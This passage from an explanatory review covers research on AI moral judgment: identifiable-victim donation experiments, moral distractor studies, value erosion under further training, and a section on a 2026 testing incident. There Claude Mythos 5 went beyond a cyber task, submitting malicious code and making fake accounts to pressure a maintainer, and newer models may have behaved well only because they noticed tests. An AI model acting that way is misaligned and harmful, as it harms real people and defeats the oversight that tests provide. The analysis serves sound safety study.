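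Dale and Saad also see a technical danger. A system that first meets debunking arguments after its release might change its values in response. Training it to accept only the good arguments might not help, because it could generalize them too far. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins, it might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. People can make the same mistake, but a system that acts for millions of users could do more damage. Dale and Saad favor a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence and none has complete control.

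### Do language models prefer one named victim?

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran 51,955 trials to test whether 16 language models show the identifiable-victim effect and related patterns. In the basic experiment, a model read about either one named person in need or statistics on a large group, then decided how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. The average donation was $4.06 for the identified victim and $3.79 for the statistical ones, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, though results varied widely between models.

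| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base version | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to what their current systems would do.

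An *instruction-tuned* model has been trained further to follow requests and give answers that people like. Raiyan suspects that this training enlarges the effect, because people reward answers that sound caring. The results for the two versions of LLaMA 3 70B are consistent with this, but the versions may differ in other ways. The effect was also smaller in dollars than the values of d suggest. The tuned version gave identified victims an average of $5.00, the maximum, so its answers hardly varied, which made d high even though the difference was only 99 cents. Some models built for reasoning reversed the effect, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, another leading model, showed it strongly (d = 1.00).

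The size of the effect depended heavily on how a model was told to reason. In one experiment, the effect was 0.15 without special instructions. It rose to 0.41 when Raiyan asked for step-by-step reasoning about the situation and the impact of a donation, and to 0.28 when the instructions directed attention to the victims' feelings. It disappeared when the models had to reason about lives saved per dollar (d = −0.05). Average gifts to both kinds of victim were higher in that condition than without instructions, so the effect did not disappear because the models became less generous. What the reasoning is about matters here, as it does in the human debate about whether reasoning widens concern.

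Other experiments found that the models responded only weakly to the number of victims. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. When the prompt gave full personal details, one victim and a group of eight received almost the same amount. Nearly all the models could explain the identifiable-victim effect when asked, but warning them about it lowered only their gifts to statistical victims, by about 18 cents, and did not reduce what they gave to identified victims.

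### Copying people or generalizing like them

These results are closer to those of the famous early experiments on giving than to how people actually behave. Raiyan compares the models with an older human average of 0.10, but the large recent experiments found that identifying a victim makes little or no difference to what people give. The models may have picked up the pattern from charity appeals, which often feature one child because fundraisers expect that to work, or from text about the experiments themselves. Some of Raiyan's prompts used the name Rokia and her age and country, which come from the best-known study.

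In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave language models moral questions preceded by short, irrelevant passages, such as a description of a foul smell. Unpleasant passages generally made the models judge more harshly and made them less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules. In one small model, the probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30 percent on average, even in easy cases. But pleasant and neutral passages also lowered it, so much of the fall may have come from adding any extra text. GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, changed little when judging other people's actions. The harsher judgments match the results of early studies of disgust in humans, but larger studies have mostly failed to confirm those results.

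A model *inherits* a human pattern if it reproduces something that people wrote, and it *generalizes* as people do if it extends something newly learned to unfamiliar cases the way people would. Most of the evidence so far concerns inheritance. It does not show that a model would react to a new kind of situation as humans reacted to cities or television, because the training text already describes those reactions. Inheritance is also imperfect. In Raiyan's models, identifying details raised gifts to groups slightly more than gifts to single victims, so the models did not show the singularity effect.

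Researchers could run a better test by teaching volunteers and models the same invented rule, such as a duty to help imaginary creatures, using only blue ones as examples. They could then describe a green one in trouble and ask whether the duty applies. Since nobody has written about these creatures, a model could not copy the human answer, so agreement would be better evidence that people and models generalize alike.

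### Does a trained value survive more training?

Two recent experiments come closer to testing generalization, because the researchers instilled the values themselves. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had been trained on 3,000 artificial texts expressing compassion for animals. They trained one copy further on 5,000 examples of helpful answers and another on 5,000 examples of computer code. Another AI model then graded all three versions' answers to questions involving animals.

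| Version | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion training only | 60% | 39% |
| Then helpful answers | 36% | 23% |
| Then computer code | 65% | 49% |

Training the model to be helpful weakened its compassion, although none of that training was designed to make it callous. Seawell and colleagues think that related lessons compete for the same internal features, whereas training on code leaves those features mostly unchanged. The pattern also appeared in languages that the later training did not use, so English phrasing alone does not explain it.

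Coding training did not protect the compassion in every case. When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, the model scored 15 percent across all the questions after helpfulness training and 30 percent after coding training. Averaging the first row of the table suggests the original model would have scored about 44 percent. The evidence comes from one small model, and the grades measure what it writes about animals. A model trained on helpful answers may have learned to leave out considerations that nobody asked for. That would still matter if people relied on it to mention them.

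In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested whether a model can apply a moral theory to new cases. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 dilemmas in which moral theories disagree. In one example, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the deontological answer was to refuse. The model earned points for choosing the theory's answer and for using its vocabulary.

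An and Du then tested the model on 50 dilemmas it had not seen, scoring its leaning toward each theory from 0 to 1. The utilitarian version's score rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and the deontological version's rose from 0.21 to 0.66. Training in virtue ethics, which asks what a good person would do, did not raise the score from its starting point of 0.59.

The model had evidently learned more than a list of answers. But the new dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same format, so the distribution shift was mild. An and Du also reported each version's best score during training, and the deontological version got worse after its peak. A model that picks the utilitarian option in a two-choice quiz might act differently on a long task with internet access.

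### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

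In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

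A system's correct moral verdict therefore does not show that it will act on that verdict, just as ethics professors' expertise does not seem to make them behave better than their colleagues. The investigation does not establish where the behavior came from. The model may have practiced on so many artificial networks that it learned to treat the people in a hacking task as unreal. That assumption would have held in training and failed once the internet connection was live, much like the charity's rule about spelling mistakes. But this is a conjecture, and the same reasoning could instead be a rationalization for finishing the task.

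XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, says that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. If they behaved well because they noticed the test, they might not behave well outside tests.

### What developers can do that evolution and parents cannot

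AI developers have an advantage over both trainers in the analogies because they can choose what a system learns from. Natural selection could not prepare foragers for television or bank transfers, but a developer who expects a model to advise donors can train it on thousands of decisions about distant strangers. The developer still has to think of the relevant cases and judge them well. Commercial reasons also affect what developers include, and the experiment on compassion for animals suggests that training for one desirable quality can weaken another.

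Developers can also test a system before they release it and retrain it if it does badly. They can present the same moral crisis a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and restore an earlier version if training fails. Parents can't do this with a child. These advantages make the human record a less worrying precedent than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, at least while systems are too weak to resist correction. But a test is useful only if the system would behave the same way outside it, and the disagreement over the newer Claude models shows how hard that can be to establish.

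Developers can copy an AI system exactly, whereas a kind person's children may not be kind. But copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose that each of 1,000 human caseworkers has an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a new kind of request. About ten will get it wrong, and some of the other 990 may notice. If 1,000 copies of one AI system receive the same request, they are likely to all get it right or all get it wrong, and if they all get it wrong, no other copy will catch the mistake. Once someone outside notices, though, the developer can correct every copy within a week, which would be much harder with 1,000 caseworkers.
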